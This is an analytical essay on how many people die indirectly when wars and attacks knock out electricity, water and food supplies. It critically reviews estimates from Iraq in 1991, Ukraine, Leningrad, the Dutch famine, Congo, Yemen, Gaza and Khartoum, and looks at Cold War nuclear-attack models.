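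In *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2018), the US President's National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel of executives and officials, considered an outage that comes with little or no warning, lasts for weeks or months, affects tens of millions of people in several states and exhausts the mutual aid by which utilities lend each other crews. The council concluded that existing plans and resources would be inadequate. Its recommendations included making sure that gas pipelines could keep supplying the power stations needed to restart the grid, and creating "community enclaves", where a district would concentrate essential services so that people could stay near home. These conclusions draw largely on interviews with people who run infrastructure and emergency services, so they are better evidence about the state of planning than about how many people would die.

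### Nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, about 6% of its full power at first and less than 0.5% after a day. Pumps have to carry this heat away, and pools of used fuel also need cooling. If the grid fails, diesel generators supply the power. American plants generally keep about a week's worth of diesel on site, and since 2011 their operators have added portable pumps and generators and set up shared depots of spare equipment.

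They did so because of Fukushima, where an earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactor cores melted within days. The National Academies' review, *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2016), found that used fuel in a pool at a fourth reactor was nearly exposed, and that water leaking into the pool by accident helped keep it covered. Radiation has killed few people there, if any, but officials in the prefecture have attributed more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath, many of them among old people who had to leave hospitals and care homes.

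Evacuating people after a nuclear accident would probably kill more of them during a national blackout, because they would have no heated town with working hospitals to go to. But decay heat falls quickly, and a plant that has been shut down for some weeks needs fairly little diesel and water to stay safe. A government with any diesel left would probably send it to nuclear plants early. Accidents at one or two plants might add thousands of deaths, far fewer than the loss of insulin and dialysis across the country would cause. This is much less certain if dozens of plants run short of diesel at the same time.

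### Length, width and help

The toll of a long outage depends mostly on how long it lasts, how wide an area it covers and whether help can come from outside. More reserves run out as the outage goes on, and a wider outage leaves fewer people with power who can help refill them. When Puerto Rico lost power, there were about a hundred people elsewhere in the United States who had it for each person who didn't, because the island has about 1% of the country's population. In an outage affecting half the country's population, there would be only one. *Managing disaster risk associated with critical infrastructure systems* (Davidson, Kendra and colleagues, 2022) points out that people also cope differently when a failure is widespread. A family can drive to relatives in the next town only if that town has power. Even a small outage can be deadly if help can't get in, and an attacker can keep closing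 ports and firing on repair crews long after the day or two it takes a hurricane to move on.

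## Attacks on electricity and water in past wars

In early 1991 a US-led coalition bombed Iraq for six weeks, and an international embargo then kept the country from buying much of what it needed to recover. The best-known estimate is that the war's effects on health caused 111,000 deaths in Iraq in 1991 alone. Russia has attacked Ukraine's energy system since October 2022, but rich neighboring countries send Ukraine equipment and electricity. There appears to be no measured estimate of deaths in Ukraine from cold or lost power.

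### Iraq's power and water

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the United Nations imposed sanctions four days later. Iraq had imported about 70% of its food, so the government began rationing in September. *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990* (Dyson, 2006) reports that prices and malnutrition were already rising before the bombing began on 17 January 1991. The ceasefire came on 28 February. Shiites in the south and Kurds in the north rose up immediately afterwards, and the army crushed the southern uprising.

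By the end of the bombing, Iraq's power stations produced only a few per cent of their pre-war output, and by May they had recovered to about a quarter. With little power for pumps and filters, taps in many districts ran dry or delivered poorly treated water. Sewage pumps stopped too, so waste backed up into streets and ran untreated into the rivers that supplied towns downstream. Doctors saw more typhoid, cholera and severe diarrhoea as the weather warmed. The embargo slowed repairs. *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991), the report of an international team that worked in Iraq that summer, called for spare parts for power generation, water purification and sewage treatment, as well as food and medicine.

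### The 1991 child survey

The same team measured child deaths and reported the results in detail in *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio and colleagues, 1992). They chose 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households to represent the whole country. Interviewers asked every woman aged 15 to 49 for the birth date of each child she had had since January 1985 and, if the child had died, the date of death. The women reported 16,076 children, of whom 768 had died. Adjusted for age, the death rate after the war began was 3.2 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 3.7).

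In terms of births, deaths before the age of five rose from about 43 per 1,000 to about 128. The reported total of 46,900 excess deaths between January and August 1991 follows if there were some 550,000 births in those eight months, a plausible number for 18 million people with large families:

(128 − 43) ÷ 1,000 × 550,000 births = about 46,900 deaths

The ages at which the children died fit an epidemic of infection and hunger. Deaths in the first month of life, which mostly result from problems at birth, rose 1.8-fold, while deaths at 1 to 11 months rose 4.1-fold. Dirty water could cause that pattern, but so could a shortage of food or weeks in a refugee camp.

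Dirty water explains the regional figures less well. The child death rate rose 5.3-fold in the north and 3.4-fold in the south, but only 1.9-fold in the centre and 1.7-fold in Baghdad, even though Baghdad depended heavily on pumped water and went through the same bombing and embargo. The largest rise was in the north, where hundreds of thousands of Kurds fled into the mountains in the cold of early spring. If child deaths everywhere had risen only as much as in Baghdad, the excess would have been about 15,000 instead of 46,900. The loss of electricity and water could still have killed more than 15,000 children, because Baghdad probably got its services back sooner than Basra. But fighting and displacement probably account for much of the national rise.

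The survey's pre-war death rate was also too low. According to Daponte (1993), *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath*, the team dropped 96 children with missing information, 35 of whom had died. That removed 0.6% of the births but 4.4% of the deaths. Surveys in 1989 and 1990 had put infant mortality (deaths in the first year of life) in the low 40s per 1,000 births, compared with 32.5 in the team's data. A later UNICEF survey found an average under-five death rate of 63 per 1,000 births for 1985 to 1990. If that was the true pre-war rate, the estimate of 46,900 falls to about 36,000.

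### How Daponte reached 111,000

Daponte, a demographer on leave from the US Census Bureau, estimated deaths at all ages. She used Iraq's 1987 census to project a population of 18.4 million in 1991. She calculated that without a war, infant mortality would have been 37 per 1,000 births and about 110,000 people would have died that year. She then replaced the 37 with 93, the child survey's figure for the period after the war began. For everyone else, she used model life tables, which give the death rates at older ages that usually accompany a given level of infant mortality. Subtracting the expected deaths from the new total left 111,000 excess deaths.

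About 70,000 of those deaths were of children under 15. At the same rate, the survey's 46,900 deaths in eight months would come to almost exactly 70,000 in twelve, but the two estimates don't confirm each other because they rest on the same interviews.

The other 41,000 deaths, of people aged 15 and over, come from the life tables. Nobody had counted adult deaths from illness. In an ordinary poor country, high infant mortality goes with decades of poor nutrition and medical care, which also kill adults. But a sudden lack of clean water may kill babies without raising adult deaths nearly as much. Daponte acknowledged that the tables might not suit a population just after a war.

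She also treated 93 as the rate in August and assumed it was too low for the first half of the year and too high for the second, so the errors would cancel out. But the survey's figure was an average for January to August, which included the worst months, so applying it to the whole year probably overstates the number of deaths.

The Census Bureau's estimate was 70,000 deaths. The Bureau assumed that infant mortality rose from 67 to 81, only a quarter of Daponte's increase, yet its death toll was nearly two thirds of Daponte's, so the other assumptions clearly matter a great deal. Daponte had good reason to reject a pre-war rate of 67, because it took no account of the 1989 and 1990 surveys.

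She estimated 205,500 deaths in total for 1991: 111,000 from the war's effects on health, 56,000 soldiers and 3,500 civilians killed in the war, and 35,000 people killed in the uprisings. By these figures, the war's effects on health killed about 32 people for each civilian killed by the coalition's weapons. If soldiers and people killed in the uprisings also count as direct deaths, the ratio falls to about 1.2 to 1.

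### Bombing, embargo or civil war

Suppose a baby in Basra died of diarrhoea in June 1991. Bombs had cut the power to the waterworks, the embargo had delayed spare parts, and fighting had closed the clinic. If any one of these had not happened, the baby might have lived, so under a "but for" test, all three caused the death. Adding together the death tolls for each cause would count this baby three times.

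Iraq had hardly any places that suffered only one of these harms, so researchers have little basis for separating their effects by comparing places. The embargo covered the whole country and began before the bombing, and the uprisings started the day after the ceasefire. Daponte (2007), in *Wartime estimates of Iraqi civilian casualties*, wrote that separating the effects of war from those of sanctions "can be impossible". She suggested that demographers estimate death rates for each period and leave political scientists to divide the blame.

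The figure of 111,000 is a poor estimate of how many people died because of the bombing of power stations. It includes Kurdish children who died of exposure in the mountains and people who died because Iraq could not pay for imported food and medicine.

### The falsified surveys

Much larger figures circulated later in the 1990s. A small survey in Baghdad in 1995, under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, led to an estimate that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. A far bigger UNICEF survey in 1999 estimated under-five mortality in central and southern Iraq at 59 per 1,000 births in 1990, 116 in 1991 and 142 by 1998. UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s.

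Saddam Hussein's government supplied the field staff for the Baghdad survey and for the central and southern part of UNICEF's survey. Researchers later returned to the Baghdad families with outside interviewers and could not confirm many of the deaths. Three large surveys after the 2003 invasion put under-five mortality in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000. In *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) concluded that the government had rigged the 1999 data, either during the interviews or when clerks entered the answers, to get the sanctions lifted. Dyson had earlier defended those data and called tampering far-fetched, but he changed his mind as the new surveys came in, beginning with *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (Dyson, 2009).

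| Estimate | Deaths | Period | Does it rely on falsified data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascherio and colleagues | 46,900 under-fives | January to August 1991 | No |
| Daponte | 111,000 of all ages | 1991 | No, but it relies on the survey above |
| Baghdad survey, 1995 | 567,000 children | 1990 to 1995 | Probably |
| UNICEF, 1999 | 500,000 under-fives | 1991 to 1998 | Yes |
| Dyson, 2006 | 670,000 to 880,000 under-fives | 1991 to 2003 | Yes, in large part |
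| UN inquiry's working group, 2005 | 45,000 to 68,000 under-fives | 1991 to 1996 | No, but its census data had serious errors |

Nobody has shown that the 1991 survey was falsified, and its organisers kept the Iraqi authorities out of the sampling and interviews. But the discovery about the 1999 survey weakens the 1991 results, because the 1999 survey had been the main support for a sharp rise in child deaths in 1991. Surveys since 2003 show only a slight rise. Dyson and Cetorelli think the 1991 team probably understated deaths before the war and overstated them during 1991.

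The later surveys' figures for 1991 can't be quite right either. The 2004 survey put under-five mortality at 36 per 1,000 live births in 1990 and 38 in 1991, which would mean fewer than 2,000 additional deaths of young children nationwide. Yet the flight of 400,000 Kurds that spring caused about 6,200 excess deaths, many of them among small children. The survey may have missed deaths because mothers did not mention a baby who died thirteen years earlier, or because families had emigrated. Chance alone could also shift a single year's rate by several points. The true excess among young children in 1991 was probably between 5,000 and 40,000 deaths.

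Even the highest sound estimate, Daponte's 111,000 deaths, is only 0.6% of Iraq's population. If Iraqis were without power for two thirds of the time between January and August, the survey's 46,900 child deaths equal about 16 per million person-days of outage. Adding adult deaths in the proportion Daponte estimated raises the rate to about 25, roughly three times that of the 2025 Iberian blackout. This rate includes every excess death, even those from the embargo and the mountain camps, not only those caused by the loss of electricity.

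### Ukraine's five winters of attack

Hackers cut the power to part of western Ukraine for a few hours in December 2015. Russia's sustained missile and drone attacks on the grid began on 10 October 2022. They left millions of people without electricity in freezing weather that winter, according to UN News' *Russia's energy grid attacks, torture in Ukraine, could be crimes against humanity*. Nine more waves hit the electricity system between late March and the end of August 2024, causing power cuts across the country but relatively few direct deaths. They killed at least 18 civilians near the places they struck, according to *UN human rights report says Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy system breached*, a summary of UN findings by the Ukrainian power company DTEK.

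The winter of 2025–26 was harder. Between October and March, Russia carried out at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on heating infrastructure, according to the United Nations' *UN report details increase in civilian deaths amid systematic strikes* (2026). Hundreds of thousands of people lost their heating during cold that reached −21°C. The damage was too extensive for Ukraine to fully restore its generating capacity before the next winter.

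On 21 September 2026 the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which investigates abuses in the war, warned that continuing attacks were raising the risk to civilians as the cold approached, according to *Ukraine Winter 2026* (Raftes, 2026), written for an aid charity. On 14 October Russia struck all three of Kyiv's heat-and-power plants. Three days later it launched one of the largest attacks on the power system since the war began, according to *Комісія ООН визнала російські атаки на українську енергетику воєнними злочинами* (The Village Ukraine, 2026). More than 500,000 people lost power in a single week that month, according to *Russia 'committed war crimes' on civilians in Ukraine, UN inquiry says* (deHahn, 2026).

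At the end of November, 281 settlements in the front-line Donetsk region had no electricity and 88 had no gas, according to Ukrinform's *На Донеччині на кінець листопада без світла були понад 280 населених пунктів* (2026). Hundreds of thousands of customers across Ukraine had long outages, and the International Energy Agency warned of a winter power shortage, according to Walla's *בלי חשמל ובקור מקפיא* (2026). Meduza's *Every winter, Russia tries to freeze Kyiv into submission* (2026) reports that many forecasters expect this winter to be the hardest yet.

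### Ukraine's uncounted deaths

In October 2026 the Commission concluded that the attacks were war crimes and crimes against humanity. It relied partly on the accounts of 255 people who had lived through the previous winter. One man in Kyiv tried to stay awake at night for fear of dying of cold in his sleep. Others went without life-support devices. The Commission's summary, *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure* (United Nations, 2026), gives no figure for deaths from cold or lost power.

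Some deaths linked to the outages are counted among those killed by weapons. Older people stayed in their flats during air raids because a power cut could have trapped them in the lift. If a missile then killed one of them, the death was counted as direct, although that person might have been in a shelter if the power had been reliable.

A large indirect toll could go unnoticed. If 30 million people each lost power for an average of eight hours a day over 150 days of winter, the outages would total 1.5 billion person-days. At the Iberian rate of 7.5 deaths per million person-days, about 11,000 people would die. The lowest and highest rates from short blackouts, 2.3 and 23, would give about 3,500 and 35,000 deaths. These figures only indicate a scale, because people cope better with scheduled outages and worse with outages that also stop the heating in a hard frost.

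If the normal death rate is 15 per 1,000 a year, about 185,000 of those 30 million people would die over 150 days anyway. A 10% error in the population estimate would change that number by 18,500, which is more than the 11,000 deaths in question. Ukraine's population is uncertain by at least 10% after years of flight and occupation. The dead would also be mostly old, and their death certificates would list heart disease or pneumonia. A researcher with daily death records for each city could make a better estimate by comparing the days after a major strike with other equally cold days, as others have done for Spain.

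The UN documented 1,272 civilians killed between December 2025 and May 2026, mostly by missiles and drones. Deaths from cold and lost power could have been fewer than that or several times as many. But a toll on the scale Daponte calculated for Iraq, 0.6% of the population, is very unlikely. In a population of 30 million, that would be 180,000 additional deaths in a year, about 40% more than normal, and doctors, undertakers and registrars would have noticed.

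### What has held deaths down

Ukraine's grid has been short of power, but it has not had a nationwide outage lasting months. Operators share out the shortage by cutting off each district in turn. A family with eight hours of electricity a day can charge phones, cook and fill containers with water, and a pumping station can refill its tanks. The same loss of generation would be much deadlier if it left a third of the country with no power at all.

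Crews can keep Ukraine's power system going because foreign governments and companies have donated transformers, generators and equipment from closed power stations. Ukraine connected its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022 and can import a little over 2 gigawatts, perhaps an eighth of peak winter demand. Its remaining nuclear plants supply more than half of its electricity.

Essential services also have their own supplies. In October 2026 Kyiv was giving its hospitals backup generators and stocks of fuel, water, medicine and food, and the work was due to finish by the end of November, according to UNN's *Щоб жодна лікарня не зупинила роботу* (2026). Cities also run public shelters where people can get warm and charge their devices. These measures do little for people who can't get down the stairs of a tower block.

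More than five million Ukrainians have taken refuge abroad, so fewer people depend on the damaged grid. Most of them travelled by train or car to countries with heated homes and working hospitals, which probably saved many lives. The Kurds who fled their homes in Iraq in 1991 went on foot into mountains without shelter or medical care, and many probably died as a result.

Nobody has measured how much each of these protections contributes. Repairs and imported electricity probably matter most, because without them people would have to rely entirely on generators and shelters, which need fuel deliveries.

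### From damage to mass death

Iraq lost a larger share of its electricity than Ukraine has, and within days. That alone could explain a higher death toll. Iraq's population was also much younger, and small children die quickly when the water is dirty. Ukraine's main danger is cold, which mostly kills old people. Iraq's death toll is also disputed, and nobody has counted Ukraine's, so the comparison can't show how many more people died for a given amount of damage.

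The experience of Iraq and Ukraine suggests that damage to power and water kills many more people when they also can't get food, replacement parts or a safe place to go. All of Iraq lost power, but child death rates were highest where families fled or rebels fought. Iraq had also depended on imported food and could no longer sell oil to pay for it, although rationing kept a basic diet within reach of most families. Ukraine, by contrast, normally exports grain, and trucks and trains still cross its western border.

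Repeated attacks can wear down these protections. Ukraine entered the winter of 2026–27 with less generating capacity than it needed, and each wave of attacks used up equipment that would take months to replace. If attacks outpaced repairs for long enough, rolling outages could become continuous in some cities, and the residents of whole districts would have to leave in midwinter. Much of the help that prevents this comes from Poland, Romania and other countries whose power stations and factories Russia has not bombed.

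## Hunger, disease and the ratio of indirect to direct deaths in past wars

Most of Ukraine has had enough to eat during its winters of power cuts. Where food runs out as well, far more people die, many of them from infections that a well-fed person would probably survive. Writers often estimate these indirect deaths by assuming four for each direct death. The evidence for this ratio is weak, and recent studies of Gaza and Khartoum found far fewer indirect deaths than it implies.

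### How war starves people

Yemen imported about 90% of its wheat before its war escalated in 2015, so restrictions on its ports soon raised the price of bread. Harvests fail more slowly, when farmers flee or when seed, fuel and fertiliser don't arrive by planting time. If lorries have no diesel, food can rot in one district while people starve in the next. War also takes away the money people need to buy food. From 2016, many of Yemen's public employees went months without pay. Armed groups can also block aid. During the siege of El Fasher in Sudan, from May 2024 to October 2025, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces stopped nearly all aid convoys.

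In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished a fall in the amount of food from a fall in people's ability to obtain it. He used "entitlement" for everything a person can lawfully get by growing food, selling possessions, working for wages or receiving state support. Suppose a labourer earns 10 coins a day and the family's daily grain costs 5. If the price of that grain rises to 20 but the wage doesn't change, the family can buy only half of what it needs, even if every warehouse is full.

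Sen argued that people starved in Bengal in 1943, when two to three million died, because they couldn't afford food. By Sen's figures, the food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, but military spending had driven up the price of rice and rural wages lagged far behind. Some historians think the harvest was much worse than the official figures indicated. The distinction between unaffordable food and a lack of food still matters for relief, because cash can save people who can't afford the food around them but is useless in a city where there is none to buy. Sen acknowledged that the theory doesn't cover looting, which is a serious gap in wartime.

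Hunger often kills through disease. In the International Rescue Committee's last survey in Congo, households in the east blamed malnutrition for only 4% of deaths, compared with 26% for fever or malaria and 9% for diarrhoea. Measles accounted for nearly a tenth of deaths among children under five there. Many of the people who died of these diseases would probably have survived if they had been better fed, but a count of starvation deaths would leave them out.

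### Leningrad and the western Netherlands

German forces cut Leningrad's last land link on 8 September 1941, with about 2.5 million civilians inside. From 20 November to 25 December the daily bread ration was 250 grams for manual workers and 125 grams for office workers, dependants and children. The bread contained cellulose and other fillers, and 125 grams supplied less than 300 kilocalories. Other rationed foods often failed to arrive. Power stations ran short of fuel, the trams stopped, and people fetched water from holes in the river ice.

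Historians commonly put the civilian toll at around 800,000, most of it in the first winter. Shelling and bombing killed about 17,000, so some 47 people died indirectly for each civilian killed by weapons. (Under the United Nations rule that intentional starvation is a direct cause, nearly all of these deaths would be direct.) Officials recorded about 97,000 deaths in January 1942, compared with roughly 4,000 in an ordinary month. About 2.3 million people were then in the city:

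93,000 excess deaths ÷ (2.3 million people × 31 days) = about 1,300 per million person-days

That is more than 170 times the rate in the 2025 Iberian blackout. Deaths fell sharply during 1942, long before the siege ended. Lorries brought food across frozen Lake Ladoga and carried out more than half a million people between January and April, and boats took over after the thaw. The food also went further because so many people had died or left. Soviet troops opened a narrow land corridor in January 1943 and lifted the siege a year later.

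The Dutch famine began with a transport failure in September 1944. Railway workers went on strike to help the Allied advance, and the German occupiers retaliated by banning food shipments to the west of the country, where about 4.3 million people lived. They eased the ban in November, but fuel was scarce by then and the canals soon froze. The official ration in the western cities fell below 1,000 kilocalories a day in late November and to about 580 by the end of February. Most homes had no gas or electricity. Allied aircraft began dropping food on 29 April 1945, with German consent, and the occupation ended a week later.

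About 20,000 people died, or 0.5% of the population. Over six months that is about 26 deaths per million person-days, roughly three times the Iberian rate and a fiftieth of Leningrad's in its worst month. The Dutch also got food from outside the ration. People cycled to farms and traded linen and jewellery for potatoes, churches sent thousands of children to the countryside, and Sweden shipped in flour. The country still had food, so a family's survival depended largely on whether it could reach a farm and had something to trade. Access also mattered in Leningrad, which had far too little food for everyone. A bakery worker there was much more likely to live than a pensioner with a dependant's card.

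### Where four to one comes from

The four-to-one ratio of indirect to direct deaths comes from *Global Burden of Armed Violence* (2008). Small Arms Survey, a Swiss research centre, produced the report for the Geneva Declaration, an agreement among governments to reduce armed violence. Incident reports showed about 52,000 direct deaths a year in the world's conflicts from 2004 to 2007. Multiplying that by four gave "at least 200,000" indirect deaths a year.

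The four was an assumption, and a note in the report supports it with "a qualitative assessment" of the main conflicts. The evidence behind it is a table of 13 conflicts, mostly in poor countries. In 12 of them the ratio ranges from 2.3 in Darfur to 15.7 in Sierra Leone, with a median of about 5, and in Kosovo there were no measurable indirect deaths at all. Four is therefore a cautious choice from the table, but many of the table's ratios could easily be very different:

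| Conflict | Published ratio | Reason for doubt | Ratio after one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003–07 | 3.0 | Indirect deaths come from a survey, direct deaths from incident reports | 1.7, with both from the survey |
| Sierra Leone, 1991–2002 | 15.7 | Depends on how fast the population would have grown in peace | About 3, at the lowest growth rate ever measured there |
| South Sudan, 1999–2005 | 9.0 | Uses "over 90%" instead of the actual indirect share | About 310, with the study's own count of direct deaths |
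| Iraq, 1991 | 3.3 | Leaves out soldiers | 1.2, with soldiers |

For Sierra Leone, researchers projected the population from 1990 to 2002 as if there had been no war, and counted the shortfall of 462,000 people as war deaths. This also counts babies who were never born because of the war. In South Sudan, the researchers found records of only 1,381 violent deaths and probably missed most of the killings. Even if they missed 90%, the ratio of indirect to direct deaths would still be about 30 to 1. But in two of the three regions, all the excess deaths come from the gap between an observed death rate of 0.58 per 10,000 people a day and an assumed baseline of 0.5. The rows for Congo, Burundi and Congo-Brazzaville rely on surveys by the International Rescue Committee, whose Congo estimates are disputed.

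The figure of 52,000 direct deaths is also too low, because incident reports may capture only a quarter to a half of violent deaths. If the true number was twice as high, the same ratio would give more than 400,000 indirect deaths a year.

### Yemen's modelled toll

*Assessing the Impact of War in Yemen* (Hanna, Bohl and Moyer, 2021), a study for the UN's development agency, estimated the war's toll at 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021. Nearly 60% of these deaths were indirect, mostly among young children, or about 1.5 indirect deaths for each direct one.

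Nobody counted these deaths, so Hanna and colleagues estimated them by running a computer model of Yemen's economy, farming, water supply and health with and without the war. They estimated that about 58,000 young children died because of the war in 2021, or one every nine minutes. This estimate depends partly on how well Yemen would have done without the war, and the country was already very poor and short of water.

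Hanna and colleagues also projected that if the war continued to 2030, it would kill 1.3 million people, more than 70% of them indirectly. The ratio would then be at least 2.3 to 1. It rises because poverty and malnutrition build up over the years, so the same war can have quite different ratios depending on when researchers measure it. (A truce in April 2022 stopped most of the fighting, so the projection itself is out of date.)

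### The dispute over Congo

The International Rescue Committee's estimate of 5.4 million excess deaths in Congo combines surveys of very different quality. About 2.5 million of the deaths come from its first two rounds, which covered eight areas of the east that were not randomly selected. Another 735,000 fall in a 20-month gap between surveys, and the committee estimated them by averaging the death rates it had measured before and after.

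The later surveys were nationwide, so the main dispute there is over the baseline. A worked example by the economist Michael Spagat, in *Estimating the Human Costs of War*, applies both proposed rates, 1.5 and 2.0 deaths per 1,000 people a month, to the 2004 survey, which found a rate of 2.1 among 63.7 million people over 15 months:

(2.1 − 1.5) ÷ 1,000 × 15 months × 63.7 million people = about 573,000 excess deaths

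(2.1 − 2.0) ÷ 1,000 × 15 months × 63.7 million people = about 96,000 excess deaths

Raising the baseline death rate by a third cuts the estimate of excess deaths by five sixths. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. For May 2001 to April 2007, the 95% confidence interval is 1.3 to 4.5 million excess deaths with the committee's baseline, and −550,000 to 2.4 million with the higher one. The death rates the committee measured may also be too high, because a separate national health survey found about half as much child mortality.

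Two Belgian demographers, Lambert and Lohlé-Tart (2008), attributed far fewer deaths to the war, about 200,000, in *Overmortality in Congo (DRC) during the 1998-2004 Conflicts*. They reconstructed Congo's population year by year from old censuses and UN estimates of births and deaths, and found that it closely matched the 25 million people who registered to vote in 2005 and 2006. In this reconstruction, life expectancy had already fallen from 52 years in 1977 to under 43 in 1998. For the war to have caused four million deaths, life expectancy without it would have had to jump to 60. They therefore blame most of Congo's premature deaths on the decay of the state under Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled until 1997.

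But the electoral roll can't be used to count the deaths of small children. A child who died before five during the war would have been at most 12 in 2005 if still alive, too young to vote, and almost half of the deaths in the committee's last survey were of children under five. The reconstruction also uses a smooth line through UN mortality estimates about ten years apart, which would hide a wartime peak.

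Kapend, Bijak and Hinde (2020), in *The Democratic Republic of the Congo armed conflict 1998-2004*, used the 1984 census and national household surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2007 to estimate 1 to 1.9 million excess deaths between 1998 and 2007. They gave a range because the result depends heavily on the baseline death rate. They put the death rate in the 1984 census at close to 1.6 per 1,000 a month, whereas Congo Research Group gives 1.3, so the committee's baseline of 1.5 may not have been as cautious as it seemed. Their estimate is probably the best, because it uses national data on children and avoids the committee's unrepresentative early surveys.

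The Small Arms Survey estimates that Congo had about 51,000 violent deaths a year from 1998, or roughly 440,000 by April 2007. With Kapend and colleagues' totals, the ratio would be between 1.3 and 3.3, rather than the 9 in the 2008 table. The number of violent deaths is also very uncertain, so this range is only a rough guide.

### Gaza and Khartoum

In July 2024 Khatib, McKee and Yusuf, in a letter to *The Lancet*, applied the four-to-one ratio to the 37,396 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had reported. They suggested that the war could eventually cause up to 186,000 deaths. Around the end of that year, a team led by Spagat surveyed 2,000 households in Gaza and estimated 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025 (95% confidence interval 63,600 to 86,800), many more than the ministry had counted. The team also estimated 8,540 excess deaths from other causes (4,540 to 12,500).

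That is about one indirect death for every nine direct ones. Four indirect deaths for every direct one would have meant 300,000. The letter's estimate included deaths still to come, so the survey doesn't refute it, but the ratio plainly failed as a guide to the first 15 months. Indirect deaths were probably a small share because Gaza's people were young and well vaccinated before the war, aid agencies kept some food and medical care going, and bombing killed people very quickly. The ratio for the whole war is probably higher. In August 2025 the IPC, the UN-backed system for classifying food crises, confirmed a famine in and around Gaza City.

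Maysoon Dahab and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (2024) estimated that about 61,000 people died in Khartoum State from April 2023 to June 2024, including 26,000 from violence. They compared lists of the dead from two surveys and from social media obituaries, and used the overlap to estimate how many deaths were missing from all the lists. The less the lists overlap, the more deaths are missing. Some of the 35,000 people who died from other causes would have died without the war, so there were fewer than 1.4 indirect deaths for each violent one. Khartoum is a poor guide to the rest of Sudan because the worst hunger has been in Darfur and Kordofan, where nobody has measured deaths as carefully.

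### Why a ratio from one war does not fit another

According to the Small Arms Survey, the ratio depends mainly on how healthy people were before the war, how quickly relief arrived, and how long and intense the fighting was. In Kosovo in 1998–99, clinics were decent, relief came quickly and the war was short. Some wars affect such a small part of a country that national death rates keep falling. Andrew Mack, director of the Human Security Report, told a United Nations press conference in 2010 that this was common.

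A more basic problem with the ratio is that direct and indirect deaths have largely separate causes. A shell that hits a crowded market kills many people directly and few indirectly, while one that shuts down a waterworks at night may do the opposite. A high-altitude nuclear explosion would kill almost nobody on the ground directly, so multiplying its direct deaths by four would give a toll close to zero, however many people later died from the loss of power.

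A rich country also differs from most of those in the 2008 table in ways that could raise or lower the ratio. Children under five made up 19% of the people in the last Congo survey but are less than 6% of Americans, most American children are vaccinated against measles, and malaria is rare in the United States. On the other hand, few Americans could grow their own food or draw water from a well, and millions depend on drugs and machines that most Congolese villagers never had. The western Netherlands in 1944 is a closer match, but Dutch farms then relied heavily on horses and hand labour, and hungry people could reach them by bicycle.

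Excess deaths per person-day are a better starting point than the ratio of indirect to direct deaths, because they don't depend on how many people the weapons killed, but it is hard to choose which rate to use. At the Dutch rate, about 3.1 million people would die if 330 million lived under such conditions for a year. The rate from Leningrad's worst month can't be applied to a whole year, because food supplies and the number of people to feed were both changing fast.

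### Hunger far from the fighting

These ratios also leave out people who die in countries that are not at war. About a fifth of the world's oil and a third of the fertiliser traded by sea normally pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The 2026 war of the United States and Israel against Iran largely halted fertiliser shipments from the Gulf, according to Geo News' *Failure to activate Hormuz fertiliser plan could trigger food crisis* (2026). Fighting around the Red Sea and the Black Sea was disrupting food and fuel shipments as well, according to the World Food Programme's *What do disruptions in major trade routes mean for food security?*

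In June the head of the UN's agricultural development fund said that fuel and fertiliser prices were leading farmers to delay planting (The Irish Times, *UN agency chief warns of coming food crisis due to Iran war*, 2026). In October an official overseeing a UN-backed plan to ship fertiliser through the Strait of Hormuz warned of a food crisis in parts of Asia and Africa unless Washington and Tehran agreed to the plan within weeks (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*, 2026). In mid-November the UN was still urging both governments to let fertiliser through, and a senior official said that shortages could push 45 million people into severe food insecurity (AFP, *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz*).

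These are warnings, and there appears to be no measured death toll. Officials gave similar warnings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but grain prices fell back within months as other exporters sold more and a deal reopened Ukraine's ports. A fertiliser shortage takes longer to do harm, because farmers who go without fertiliser at planting time lose part of a harvest months later. If the shortage raised the death rate among those 45 million people by 1 per 1,000 over a year, 45,000 more people would die. An increase of that size, spread across dozens of countries with poor records, would be very hard to detect.

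## Cold War models of economic collapse after a nuclear attack

People in the western Netherlands in 1944 and in Yemen after 2015 could get some food from places the war had not wrecked. During the Cold War, American officials had to plan for a nuclear attack that might leave few such places. They had estimates of how many people the explosions would kill, but they also wanted to know whether the remaining economy could keep the survivors alive. In one study, the United States recovered fully within about fifteen years. In another, which modeled a much smaller attack, more than half of all Americans died within two years, mostly of hunger. Much of the disagreement comes from untestable assumptions about how soon transport would return and how survivors would behave.

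### Ten missiles, and a race against dwindling stocks

The Senate asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on science, to describe what a nuclear war would do to civilians. OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) includes a case in which each superpower fires ten missiles, each carrying several warheads, at the other's oil refineries. The Soviet attack destroys 64% of US refining capacity and kills about 5 million people in the first weeks. The American attack destroys 73% of Soviet capacity but kills only about 1 million people, because Soviet refineries stood farther from housing and the American missiles carried smaller warheads.

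These estimates of direct deaths may be too low. Government analysts usually applied Hiroshima's death rates for a given strength of blast to bigger bombs, which could start much larger fires. In *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986) found that allowing for such fires multiplied the estimated deaths from one-megaton explosions by 1.5 to 4. They added that exposure, starvation and disease could kill as many people again, or more, but did not calculate how many.

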